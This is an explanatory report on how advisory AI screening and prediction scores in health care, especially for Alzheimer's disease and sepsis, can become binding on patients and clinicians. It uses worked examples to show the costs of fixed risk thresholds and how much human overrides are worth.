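# Binding AI Screening Decisions in Health Care: Consequences for Patients and Proposed Safeguards

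## Advisory and binding AI results in screening

Screening means testing people who feel healthy in order to find the few who have a disease, or the beginnings of one, before it causes symptoms. Examples include screening for breast, cervical and bowel cancer. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of this work. Software trained on earlier scans or medical records estimates how likely a person is to have a disease or develop one. People write the rules for what happens after the estimate. A hospital may leave its doctors free to ignore it, or may let it determine whether someone gets another test, a treatment, or only an all-clear letter.

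### From invitation to next step

Suppose a woman of 60 lives in a country with a breast screening program. *A short guide to cancer screening* (WHO Regional Office for Europe, 2022) describes screening as a pathway rather than a single test, and the pathway starts well before she meets anyone. Staff use a register to work out who is eligible, and she receives a letter because she is in the age group.

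The letter should prepare her to decline as well as accept. In *Informed choice*, the UK National Screening Committee says such letters should cover the condition, the test, the possible benefits and harms (including false alarms and missed cases), and how to opt out of further invitations. It considers accepting and declining "equally valid choices".

She accepts and has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Software analyzes the images and produces a risk score, a model's estimate of the probability that a person has, or will develop, a condition. (A screening program could instead skip the scan and run the software on records her doctor already keeps.) Someone has already chosen a threshold, the score at or above which the program flags a person for action. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent and her score is 7 percent.

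That does not mean she has cancer. *NHS screening explained*, the British government's guide to screening in the National Health Service, compares the test to a sieve. Most people pass through, meaning they have a low chance of having the condition. Those left in the sieve have a higher chance and are offered further investigation. For her, that would be more images and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample. With a score of 3, she would have received a normal result by post and a new invitation after an agreed interval, such as two years. Even with a low score, she could have a cancer that the test missed, or develop one next year.

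A clinical pathway is the planned sequence of tests, referrals and treatments for a group of patients. Her pathway has at least three points at which she can refuse: the invitation, the follow-up tests and the treatment. The British guide states that people can make their own choices at each stage.

### Disease now and disease later

The score in this example concerned a cancer already in the breast. Screening, diagnosis and prediction are easily confused because one scan can serve all three. Screening means testing people without symptoms; the WHO Regional Office for Europe contrasts it with early diagnosis, the prompt recognition of cancer in people who have symptoms. Diagnosis establishes that a disease is present. Prediction concerns the future, and a predicted disease is one that a model forecasts before the person has symptoms or a diagnosis.

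The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* that Clairity Breast, a commercial product, calculates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a screening mammogram, separately from the radiologist's reading of the images. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that patients at one Boston hospital can ask for the score at a routine appointment. A woman can therefore have a clear mammogram and a high five-year score, and a biopsy at that time could not show whether the score was right.

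BrainSee, from the California company Darmiyan, is a predictive product for Alzheimer's disease. It is for people aged 55 to 95 with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, which is memory trouble that falls short of dementia. Using it on these people is not screening because they already have symptoms. The software combines a brain MRI scan, age, sex and cognitive test results into a score from 0 to 100. A score above 50 means that the patient resembles earlier patients who developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years more than those who did not. The score measures resemblance, not probability, so a score of 70 does not mean a 70 percent chance of developing dementia.

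The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized BrainSee in January 2024, and the device consultancy Innolitics, on its page *BrainSee*, reproduces the agency's summary of the evidence. Darmiyan had tested the software on past data from 198 patients at 27 North American sites, whose later history was already known. The counts give the usual measures of accuracy something to hold on to:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Of the 198 patients, 118 had developed dementia within five years. BrainSee flagged 86 of them, or 73 percent.
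- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. The other 80 patients had not developed dementia, and BrainSee cleared 77 of them, or 96 percent.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have, or will develop, the condition. BrainSee flagged 89 people and was right about 86, or 97 percent.

A flagged patient will care most about the 97 percent figure, but it is the one that applies least well to other groups. Three in five patients in the study went on to develop dementia. Among people of the same age with no symptoms, far fewer would develop it, so a larger share of the flags would be false. The study also left out 209 patients who met its selection criteria, most of them because nobody had followed them for the full five years.

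### From advisory to binding

An AI result is advisory when the clinician or patient may set it aside without needing permission or facing a penalty. BrainSee's results are officially advisory. The FDA wants doctors to read them together with a standard neurological assessment and tells them not to base decisions about a patient's care on the results alone. *Meeting the Moment*, a National Academy of Medicine paper on AI in diagnosis, says the purpose of such tools is to augment clinicians' expertise and patient care "rather than dictate it". Advisory use also depends on clinicians understanding the results. When 15 physicians tried BrainSee under simulated conditions, three errors occurred because a user misunderstood the output or the product's purpose.

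If the AI result is advisory, the radiologist treating the woman with a score of 7 sees the score, studies the images and decides whether to call her back. A default result takes effect unless someone cancels it, so the computer books the appointment and the radiologist can stop it only with an override, a human decision to depart from the AI result. A binding result settles the next step because nobody involved is allowed to set it aside, or because nobody can in practice. For example, a radiologist who is allowed to disagree may lack the time to look, or may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

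Published scales of medical AI usually measure autonomy, meaning how much the software does without a human, rather than whether its results are binding. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, for instance, places advisory tools at level 2 of a scale that starts at 0, and requires a clinician to approve or reject their output before anyone acts on it. Autonomy and bindingness often go together, but either can occur without the other. A tool that only marks a spot on an X-ray becomes binding if the hospital forbids its dentists to disagree with the mark. A result that goes out with no human involved is only a default if the patient can call and have a doctor look at the image.

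The same AI product can be advisory for some patients and results and binding for others, so calling it advisory is only meaningful if one specifies which. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose sorting cases into three groups before anyone reads them. In the first, only the AI would assess the case, and its prediction would be the final decision. In the second, only a clinician would assess it. In the third, a clinician would see the AI's prediction and the reasons for it, and could accept, reject or modify it. Their worked example is a program that reads biopsies from the large bowel, about 30 to 40 percent of which are normal. The software could report some of the normal biopsies by itself, but a pathologist would review any abnormal finding, even when the software's confidence was high. For patients in the first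 group, this is autonomous AI, because the result takes effect without a clinician first reading the image or record.

One also has to ask whom the rule binds. Here is what a score above the threshold could mean for each party.

| | Advisory | Default | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician** | May follow or ignore the score | Must act to stop the next step | Must order the next step |
| **Hospital** | Shows the score to staff | Books the next step and accepts cancellations | Must provide the next step to everyone above the threshold |
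| **Insurer** | Decides on payment without regard to the score | Pays, or charges more, unless someone shows cause | Must pay, or charge more, according to the score |
| **Patient** | May take up the next step or leave it | Has an appointment she can cancel | Must undergo the test, the treatment or the move |

Some doctors connect these levels with responsibility. In interviews in India and Singapore for *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, a senior resident said that clinicians remain responsible as long as the software has no "hard stop", because they can follow or override it. A senior consultant thought that a hospital would become liable if it required clinicians to use the software. These are two doctors' opinions about prescribing antibiotics, not statements of law, but they show how a rule that binds clinicians can shift blame as well as power away from them.

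A rule that binds a clinician does not by itself remove the patient's right to refuse. If a hospital requires its radiologists to recall everyone who scores 5 or more, the radiologist must offer a woman with that score follow-up tests, whatever he thinks of her images. She can still refuse them all, accept the extra images but not the biopsy, or accept the biopsy but not surgery. Removing those choices would require a separate, enforceable rule that applies to her, and the law of consent determines when, if ever, anyone may make such a rule.

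A patient's right to refuse protects her from a test she does not want, but it does not help her get a test that a rule withholds. If a score of 3 closes her case and no doctor may reopen it, she goes without the test, even though the rule never required her to do anything. An insurer that raises premiums for people who disregard a high score also penalizes refusal. For those people the result is no longer advisory, even if doctors remain free to ignore it.

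### The Utrecht workshop and its Alzheimer scenario

The bottom right-hand cell of the table, in which a result binds the patient herself, comes up in a Dutch study of hopes and fears about AI in radiology. Schilder, Keyser and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI in Medical Imaging*, describe a three-hour workshop they ran in Utrecht in June 2024 with 17 participants. Two were patient representatives from the hospital's patient council. The others were two radiologists, two laboratory technicians, two clinical researchers, two social scientists, three employees of hardware and software companies, a technology developer, a clinical physicist, a business developer and someone from a funding body.

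The researchers asked participants to imagine radiology in 2040, assuming that hospitals had already adopted AI and leaving practical hurdles aside. In groups of five or six, participants built scenarios and then looked for opportunities and frictions in them. In one scenario, AI was the radiologist's copilot. In another, screening took place in a touring bus or a shopping mall, and the scenario even included software that would pick out patients at risk and have them treated immediately.

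The Alzheimer scenario begins with a screening program that citizens of a certain age group attend by invitation or at their own request. AI analyzes their MRI scans, sometimes with other medical data, and predicts who is likely to develop Alzheimer's disease later in life. The aim is to identify the risk early so that people could get help and training to live independently for longer, which would also relieve family carers and hold down costs. The participants saw drawbacks in the price of the extra scanners and in incidental findings, which are abnormalities that nobody was looking for. They also wanted patients to control their results and others to see them only with the patient's voluntary consent.

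One participant in the study by Schilder and colleagues asked what might happen to a person after the prediction. Would "they", which the researchers take to mean some authority, automatically decide that you move to an Alzheimer's care home and have to sell your house? Schilder and colleagues describe this as a decision becoming "binding rather than advisory", and say that the participants discussed mandatory compliance with the AI decision as an extreme example. The person who had to comply would have no symptoms, and would be giving up her home because of a predicted disease that she might never get.

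Insurers might also want to see the predictions to set their prices. If the program had to share them, insurers could charge people higher premiums for something outside their control or, in extreme cases, deny them health or property insurance. The participants found these outcomes undesirable, and Schilder and colleagues call for regulation to prevent them. They also invoke the right not to know, which is a person's right to decline information about their own health. A compulsory scheme would end that right, because people would have to be told a prediction in order to comply with it.

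The workshop provides very little evidence for any of this. It records worries about an imagined future and doesn't show that a mandate of this kind exists or has been proposed, in the Netherlands or anywhere else. The house sale was one person's question, and the paper doesn't report how many others shared the fear. The study took place at a single Dutch hospital, and the researchers drew participants partly from an earlier workshop and their own contacts. They tried to include an insurer, but none attended, so nobody there could say what an insurance company would do with the scores. The study shows that a mixed group of patients, professionals and company staff, thinking 15 years ahead, found compulsion conceivable enough to discuss and objected to it. That is a reason to work out what a mandate would involve, but it is not evidence of how likely one is.

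Schilder and colleagues suggest that human intervention "might be the only solution". They do not specify who would intervene or with what powers, and whether the suggestion would work depends on both. A doctor bound by the same rule to follow the prediction could only pass it on. Patient representatives at the workshop had raised the risk of automation bias, so a doctor's presence alone would not have answered their concern. To help the person facing the move, someone with the information, time and authority to change the result would have to examine her case. Even that review would not stop an insurer that had lawfully received the score from repricing her policy.

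## What a fixed risk threshold does to individual patients

Every threshold produces some false alarms and misses some people who will fall ill. A binding threshold applies the same trade-off between these errors to every patient, regardless of what each stands to gain or lose by acting on the result.

### An invented screening program

In an invented example, a program screens 1,000 people aged about 70 for future Alzheimer's disease. Over the next 12 years, 100 of them will develop it and 900 will not. The software's sensitivity and specificity are both 80 percent.

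| | Will develop Alzheimer's | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| **Cleared** | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 people the software flags, 80 will get the disease, so the positive predictive value is 31 percent. This is much lower than the software's 80 percent accuracy because only 100 people will get the disease, while 900 will stay well. The software wrongly flags a fifth of those 900, or 180 people, which is more than the 80 it flags correctly.

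If the patients themselves had to follow the result, as in the Utrecht scenario, 260 people would have to move to a care home, and 180 of them would never have developed Alzheimer's. The software also clears 20 people who will develop the disease. They are less than 3 percent of everyone it clears, so an all-clear is fairly reliable, but a rule that permanently closes every cleared case denies these 20 people the early help that the program exists to give.

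The 31 percent figure is also an average. Someone whose score is just above the threshold is less likely to fall ill than someone far above it, but a fixed rule leads to the same decision for both.

### The same sum with published results

Real tests have so far performed worse than the hypothetical one. *Blood-Based Biomarkers as Predictors of All-Cause Dementia* (Sabia, Dumurgier and colleagues, 2026) measured four substances in blood that 5,225 people gave in 2012 and 2013. The participants belonged to a long-running study of London civil servants, had an average age of 69 and had no dementia diagnosis when they gave blood. National health records up to March 2025 showed that 516 of them (9.9 percent) were diagnosed with dementia of any type over a median follow-up of 12.2 years.

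These are blood tests rather than AI, but a threshold on a protein level sorts people in the same way as a threshold on a software score. The best single marker was p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that tracks Alzheimer's changes in the brain. The researchers counted the highest quarter of readings as positive, which gave a sensitivity of 59.5 percent, a specificity of 78.8 percent and a positive predictive value of 23.5 percent. They also tried rules that combined the markers. Converted to 1,000 people and rounded, their counts come to this:

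| Who gets a flag | Flags | Correct | False | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with at least one abnormal marker | 568 | 85 | 484 | 14 | 15% |
| Anyone with abnormal p-tau217 | 250 | 59 | 191 | 40 | 24% |
| Anyone with at least two abnormal markers | 277 | 62 | 215 | 37 | 22% |
| Anyone with at least three | 122 | 40 | 82 | 59 | 33% |
| Only people with all four | 32 | 14 | 18 | 85 | 43% |

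The strictest rule eliminates nearly all false alarms but misses 85 of the 99 people who will get dementia. The loosest misses 14 but gives false alarms to almost half of all the people screened. To choose between these rules, someone has to judge how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, which a blood test can't measure.

*Predicting Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis, a Decade or more Years before Onset* (Taneja, Boyce and colleagues, 2025) describes a true AI model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on medical records from a large Pittsburgh health network, using records from at least ten years before a diagnosis of Alzheimer's or dementia. On records held back for testing, the model had a sensitivity of 43 percent, a specificity of 93 percent and a positive predictive value of 53 percent.

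As with BrainSee, the last figure depends on the mix of people in the study. The study had 19,473 cases and 111,922 controls, so about 15 percent went on to get the diagnosis. In the invented group, where 10 percent will get it, the same error rates would give 43 correct flags, 63 false ones and 57 missed cases, for a positive predictive value of 41 percent. If only 5 percent were going to get it, that value would drop to 24 percent. The paper is a preprint, released before peer review, and nobody had yet tested the model on another health system's patients.

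Grande, Valletta and colleagues (2025) looked at Alzheimer's dementia separately in *Blood-based biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease and incident dementia in the community*. They studied 2,148 Swedes aged 60 or over and tested their thresholds on a fifth of them. Over ten years, the blood marker p-tau217 had a sensitivity of 73.0 percent and a specificity of 67.1 percent. Only 17.8 percent of the people it flagged developed Alzheimer's dementia, while 96.2 percent of those it cleared did not. They concluded that such blood tests were not yet suitable for screening older people without cognitive problems, though the tests might help to rule out impending dementia.

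Readers may have seen much better figures for the same blood tests, many of them from memory clinics. Researchers there ask whether a patient's brain contains amyloid, the protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, at the time of the test. Detecting amyloid is easier than predicting who will be ill in ten years, and a far larger share of the patients have the condition being tested for. Sabia and colleagues showed how much that share alone matters by recalculating their results as if half of the participants were going to develop dementia. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the positive predictive value of p-tau217 rose from 23.5 to 73.7 percent. For the same reason, *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay*, a study of a Chinese memory clinic where nearly 70 percent of participants had amyloid, advises programs that screen the general public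 to adjust the assay's threshold.

### Deriving the patient's own threshold

The arithmetic so far counts errors without weighing them. Let B be the benefit of acting for someone who would otherwise fall ill, and H the harm of acting for someone who would have stayed well. Both must be in the same units, whatever those are. If a person's probability of falling ill is p, the expected gain from acting is

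pB − (1 − p)H.

Acting is worthwhile when this is greater than zero, that is, when pB is greater than H − pH. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(H + B) > H, and so

p > H/(H + B).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, it makes sense to act when the risk is above 10 percent. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and if the harm is four times the benefit, it is 80 percent.

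*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea behind the formula to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, and notes that it also applies to decisions other than treatment, such as whether to tell someone that they have an untreatable disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's equivalent version, 1/(1 + B/H). It also warns that the calculation can go wrong when doctors define a disease by the event they hope to prevent, because they then count that event twice, in both the probability and the benefit.

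This mistake is easy to make with predicted dementia. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues compare the person's untreated risk to a simpler threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk. Imagine a drug that prevents a quarter of dementia cases and causes a serious side effect in 5 percent of users. Someone who considers the side effect as bad as dementia should take the drug if their risk is above 5/25, or 20 percent. Someone who considers it half as bad should take it above 10 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, these two people should make different choices, even if they agree on the medical facts. The general formula gives the same answers if B is the net benefit to a person who would otherwise have developed dementia, but wrong ones if B is the average benefit in a trial, because that average already includes participants who would have stayed well without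 the drug.

### Two patients with the same score

Els and Piet are invented patients. Both have a risk score of 31 percent, which we assume is accurate. The action is to move now to an apartment with nursing care in the building.

Els lives alone on a fourth floor and has thought about moving for years. For her, an unnecessary move would be a nuisance, but being unprepared for dementia would be a disaster. She judges the benefit of moving in time to be four times the harm of moving unnecessarily, so her risk threshold for moving is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. Piet shares a house with his wife and has worked on its garden for 30 years. For him, the harm of giving it up unnecessarily would equal the benefit of moving in time, so his threshold is 50 percent.

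With H as the unit, Els can expect a gain of 0.31 × 4 − 0.69 = 0.55 if she moves, while Piet can expect a loss, since 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38. If the program sets a binding threshold of 25 percent, both must move, which is wrong for Piet, and if it sets one of 40 percent, neither may move, which is wrong for Els. No threshold is right for both, because they have the same score of 31 percent and a rule based only on the score must treat them the same way.

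This is a problem only for scores between 20 and 50 percent. Below that range neither patient wants to move, and above it both do. A fixed threshold therefore does little harm if patients have similar values or if few people score in the disputed range. It would do a good deal of harm in predicting Alzheimer's, because the published tests have positive predictive values of 20 to 50 percent and people differ greatly in how they feel about leaving home.

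If the rule binds only the program, which must offer an apartment to everyone whose risk is above 25 percent, Els can accept and Piet can decline. With a threshold of 40 percent, Els would get no offer. This is a reason to set the threshold low when patients are free to refuse, although every extra offer costs money and may frighten someone who didn't need it.

The software could be designed to take patients' values into account. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), describes three designs that the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her colleagues compared. The first recommends follow-up whenever the probability passes a fixed threshold, and shows the doctor neither the probability nor the threshold. The second sets a personal threshold based on the patient's attitude to risk, but still leaves out the doctor's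 judgment. Creel and her colleagues favor the third, which tells the doctor the probability and lets the doctor and patient decide what to do. Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University also rejected the designs that left the doctor out.

The team would learn about patients' values from a short questionnaire before the examination. In one sample item, patients say whether they would rather risk surgical complications for a harmless tumor than miss a cancer. The answers would distinguish Els's preferences from Piet's. But people's answers about imagined outcomes may change once the outcome is real, so a binding personal threshold could still be wrong for the patient who supplied it.

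### What an override is worth

If a rule must stay, a human reviewer with the power to override it might repair some of the damage, depending on which flags the reviewer cancels. Suppose a careful reviewer looks at the 260 flags in the invented program and cancels half of the false alarms and a tenth of the correct flags. That spares 90 people an unnecessary intervention and denies it to 8 who needed it. The review does more good than harm when 90H is greater than 8B, that is, when the benefit of acting (B) is less than about 11 times the harm of an unnecessary intervention (H).

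Another reviewer cancels 30 percent of the flags at random. This spares 54 people who did not need action and fails 24 who did, so it is a gain only when 54H is greater than 24B, or B is less than 2.25 times H. At that ratio, the threshold H/(H + B) is 31 percent, which equals the program's positive predictive value. Random cancellation therefore helps only if the average flag was not worth acting on, in which case it would be better to cancel all the flags.

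The table shows the total result for 260 people who all share Els's values, and for 260 who all share Piet's.

| | No review | Careful review | Random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct flags acted on** | 80 | 72 | 56 |
| **False flags acted on** | 180 | 90 | 126 |
| **Total if B = 4H (Els)** | +140H | +198H | +98H |
| **Total if B = H (Piet)** | −100H | −18H | −70H |

For people like Els, careful review improves a program that was already beneficial, while random review removes almost a third of its value. People like Piet gain from either kind of review, but even after careful review they would be better off if nobody acted on their flags, because only 44 percent of the remaining flags are correct and Piet's threshold is 50 percent. He therefore still needs to be able to refuse, even with a good reviewer.

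In general, an override policy helps when the average probability of disease among the people whose flags it cancels is below the threshold H/(H + B). The careful reviewer cancels flags for 98 people, of whom 8 (about 8 percent) would have fallen ill. The random reviewer cancels flags for 78 people, of whom 24 (31 percent) would have. The number of overrides alone doesn't show whether they help, and a hospital that only counted them would find the two reviewers fairly similar.

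Cancelling flags also does not help the 20 people whom the software wrongly clears. To help them, a reviewer must be allowed to add flags. Suppose she flags 35 more people and finds 5 of the 20, so the other 30 flags are false alarms. The extra flags are worthwhile only if 5B is greater than 30H, that is, for patients who value the benefit at more than six times the harm. Els would not want them. All these rates are invented, and how much an override actually helps depends on how well real reviewers tell false alarms from correct flags.

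### Why good models disagree about one person

The discussion so far has assumed that a risk score of 31 percent is accurate. Researchers usually can't check this for an individual, because a person either falls ill or doesn't, and both outcomes are compatible with a 31 percent risk. They check scores on groups instead, but two models can pass the same checks and still give the same person very different scores.

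A common check on a model is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged, though many people would drop below the threshold. The AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how well the scores match actual risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent have the condition. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports that studies check calibration far less often than ranking.

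*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement using data on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. Of these patients, 19 percent had a clot. The researchers built five models by different methods, each using the same six facts about every patient, including age, sex, cancer and the result of a blood test for clotting. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84.

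They then compared scores for ten patients picked at random. One had a risk of 1.1 percent according to ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and 1.2 percent according to a neural network. A variant called ridge regression gave 2.8 percent, a support vector machine 10 percent and a random forest zero. Doctors commonly use a threshold of 2 percent for this condition, so two models would have flagged this patient and three would not. Another patient's scores ranged from 3 to 37 percent. Every model would have flagged that patient at the 2 percent threshold, but at 20 percent the decision would also have depended on which model was used.

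Part of the disagreement came from poor calibration. The random forest and the support vector machine were poorly calibrated, and Yusufujiang and colleagues included them to illustrate the point, not to recommend them. But logistic regression and the neural network were both well calibrated, and both had an AUC of 0.84. At the 2 percent threshold, logistic regression caught 98 percent of the clots and the neural network only 82 percent, while the neural network correctly cleared 75 percent of patients without a clot and logistic regression only 31 percent. A hospital could choose either model based on its AUC, and its patients would get very different treatment depending on which one it chose.

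That study concerned a condition that patients already had, but predictions made years ahead also differ between models. Yusufujiang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of heart disease models that included QRISK3, a calculator British family doctors use when considering whether to prescribe statins. A patient with a QRISK3 risk of about 10 percent could have a risk of 2.9 to 9.2 percent in a random forest and 2.4 to 7.2 percent in a neural network. For dementia, *Evaluating Patient Representation Strategies for Early Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease* (Farzana, Arian and Ahsan, 2026) compared two ways of feeding medical records into a model. Three years before diagnosis, their AUCs were 0.719 and 0.738, but at one fixed threshold the approach with the lower AUC found more of the future patients.

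Two models can give the same patient different risk estimates because they use different information. For example, dementia might develop in 20 percent of people with a woman's age and blood results, and in 40 percent of people with her medical history. She belongs to both groups, so both estimates can be right, and neither is more truly hers. Models that use the same information can still relate it to risk differently, especially where they have few similar patients to learn from. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that estimates also vary by chance, because another sample of patients from the same population would have produced a somewhat different model. In its simulations with small samples, one person's estimated risk could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

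A small difference in estimated risk can reverse a decision near the threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5 percent. A standard model puts his risk at 5.1 percent, so he should have the biopsy. When the researchers accounted for the model's uncertainty by averaging over the plausible values, his risk came to 4.7 percent, so he should not. A doctor who knew this could tell him that it was a close call, but a binding rule based on the standard model would require the biopsy because his estimated risk was 0.1 percentage points above the threshold.

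Most patients are far enough from the threshold that the choice of model doesn't change their result. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, many models gave strongly different probabilities for individuals but generally put more than 70 percent of patients on the same side of the threshold. But a program usually runs only one model, so patients whose result does depend on the choice of model have no way of knowing it. A dementia program would have many models to choose from. *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models*, a systematic review, found 14 that researchers had fully tested on populations other than the ones they were built on.

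### Error rates in different groups

A single threshold can produce more errors in one group than in another, even when every score is accurate. In a hypothetical example, software gives 1,000 people aged 80 and 1,000 aged 65 a risk score of either 10 or 40 percent. In both age groups, the share of people with each score who fall ill exactly matches that score. Half of the older people and a tenth of the younger people score 40 percent. The threshold is 30 percent.

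| | Aged 80 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| **Will fall ill** | 250 | 130 |
| **Missed by the software** | 50 (20%) | 90 (69%) |
| **Will stay well** | 750 | 870 |
| **Flagged anyway** | 300 (40%) | 60 (7%) |

With a fixed risk threshold, older people get most of the false alarms, and most younger people who will fall ill go unnoticed. A program could even this out by using a different threshold for each age group, but then it would treat two people with the same risk differently because of their age.

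Published error rates also differ between groups. In *Machine learning to detect Alzheimer's disease with data on drugs and diagnoses*, Wallensten, Wachtler and colleagues (2025) trained models on primary care records from the Stockholm region, using data from up to three years before an Alzheimer's diagnosis. They analyzed men and women separately, as well as people above and below 70. Among the older patients without Alzheimer's, the software wrongly flagged 34 percent of women and 26 percent of men. Among patients aged 41 to 69, 35 percent of flags were correct for men and 25 percent for women. The study matched each patient with Alzheimer's to up to ten people without it. At that age the disease is rarer in an ordinary clinic, so a far smaller share of flags would be correct there.

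Some differences come from the data rather than from how common the disease is. Riley and colleagues note that estimates are less certain for people with unusual combinations of characteristics and for groups that the training data hardly included. Other illnesses can also distort test results. Sabia and colleagues found that levels of the blood markers they studied varied with kidney function as well as age, so a person with failing kidneys might cross the threshold for reasons largely unrelated to the brain. Most of their participants were white, and they say it is unclear whether the results apply to more diverse populations. A program that made their threshold binding everywhere would apply it to many people for whom nobody has measured the error rate.

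## How advice becomes binding on clinicians and staff

Almost every organization in this section says its tool supports a professional, who makes the decision. Whether that is true depends on what happens to a nurse, doctor or case manager who disagrees with the result. They may need a superior's permission, miss a target, fear a lawsuit, or have to fill in an extra form. Most of the evidence comes from hospital wards and insurance, but a hospital could put any of these pressures on staff who disagree with a screening score.

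### Written protocols

A protocol is a written rule about what staff should do in a given situation. Many hospitals have one for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Software monitors patients' records and alerts staff when it estimates that someone may have sepsis. The protocol turns that estimate into an instruction to take specific steps, such as ordering a blood test or giving intravenous fluids.

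Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described a sepsis alert to the Wall Street Journal in 2023. According to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she was sure the alert was wrong and the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol when the software flagged a patient. She needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

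The hospital disputed her description of the rules. It told the newspaper that its protocols were recommended, not required, and that nurses did not face discipline for an override unless it was "blatantly against standards of care". The hospital said a nurse who felt strongly that a step made no sense for her patient should use her judgment and contact the physician.

In both accounts, a nurse who agrees with the alert draws the blood, while a nurse who disagrees calls a doctor. The hospital regards the call as good practice, but Beebe saw it as asking for permission. If she was right, the doctor was free to reject the alert but she was not. The hospital's exception for blatant cases also means that a nurse must guess, before overriding an alert, how her managers will later classify the override. Beebe's account is that of one nurse, who is also a union representative, as Scientific American's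 *AI enters the exam room* mentions in connection with another device at the same hospital.

The same article describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and a sepsis alert appeared. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

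The hospital would not discuss the case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams. Hart's story is also an individual account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists only the one report and gives no exact date for the event, which happened a few years before the article appeared. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the woman.

The software may have been right that she had sepsis, since a patient can have both sepsis and failing kidneys. Hart objected to the treatment, not the diagnosis. An exception for dialysis patients in the protocol would have helped in that case, but a more accurate model would not. Hart got his way only because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

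A survey by the union National Nurses United suggests that other nurses have had similar experiences. Of 1,042 registered nurses, 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. That is about 250 people. Becker's Hospital Review reports how much freedom they had:

| Could the nurse override the algorithm? | Share of those nurses | Approximate number |
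|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 43 |
| Only with permission from a doctor or supervisor | 34% | 85 |
| No | 31% | 78 |

These are nurses' reports to a union, and their understanding of the rules may differ from their hospital's written policy, as at UC Davis. But the effect on the patient is the same whether a nurse is forbidden to override an alert or only believes she is.

Some protocols require staff only to evaluate an alert, and let them conclude that nothing is wrong. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that staff there must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half of the alerts are false, and each false alert takes a nurse away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente said that the tools support clinicians, who still make the decisions.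 Both accounts can be true, because nurses are free to decide on treatment but must spend part of their shift evaluating alerts.

An alert can also prompt staff to think about a patient without requiring any other action. Researchers at Columbia University built a program called Concern, which scores patients by how often and in what way nurses check on them, on the theory that nurses look in more often when something seems wrong. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a high score prompts the nurse to work out what is going on. Early results indicated that the program warned of deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods.

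### A formula that ranks patients

The rules for allocating donated livers in the United Kingdom give doctors less discretion. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, has ranked most adults with chronic liver disease by their Transplant Benefit Score. A statistical formula estimates how long each patient would live over the next five years with a particular liver and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. A surgeon can turn down the liver on that patient's behalf but cannot redirect it to a patient the surgeon thinks needs it more.

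*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia and colleagues, 2024) modeled scores using data from patients at the Scottish transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over typically scored about twice as high as those aged 25 to 49, although their liver disease was equally severe by standard measures. The formula predicted that the older patients would die much sooner without a transplant, and that both groups would survive about the same length of time with one.

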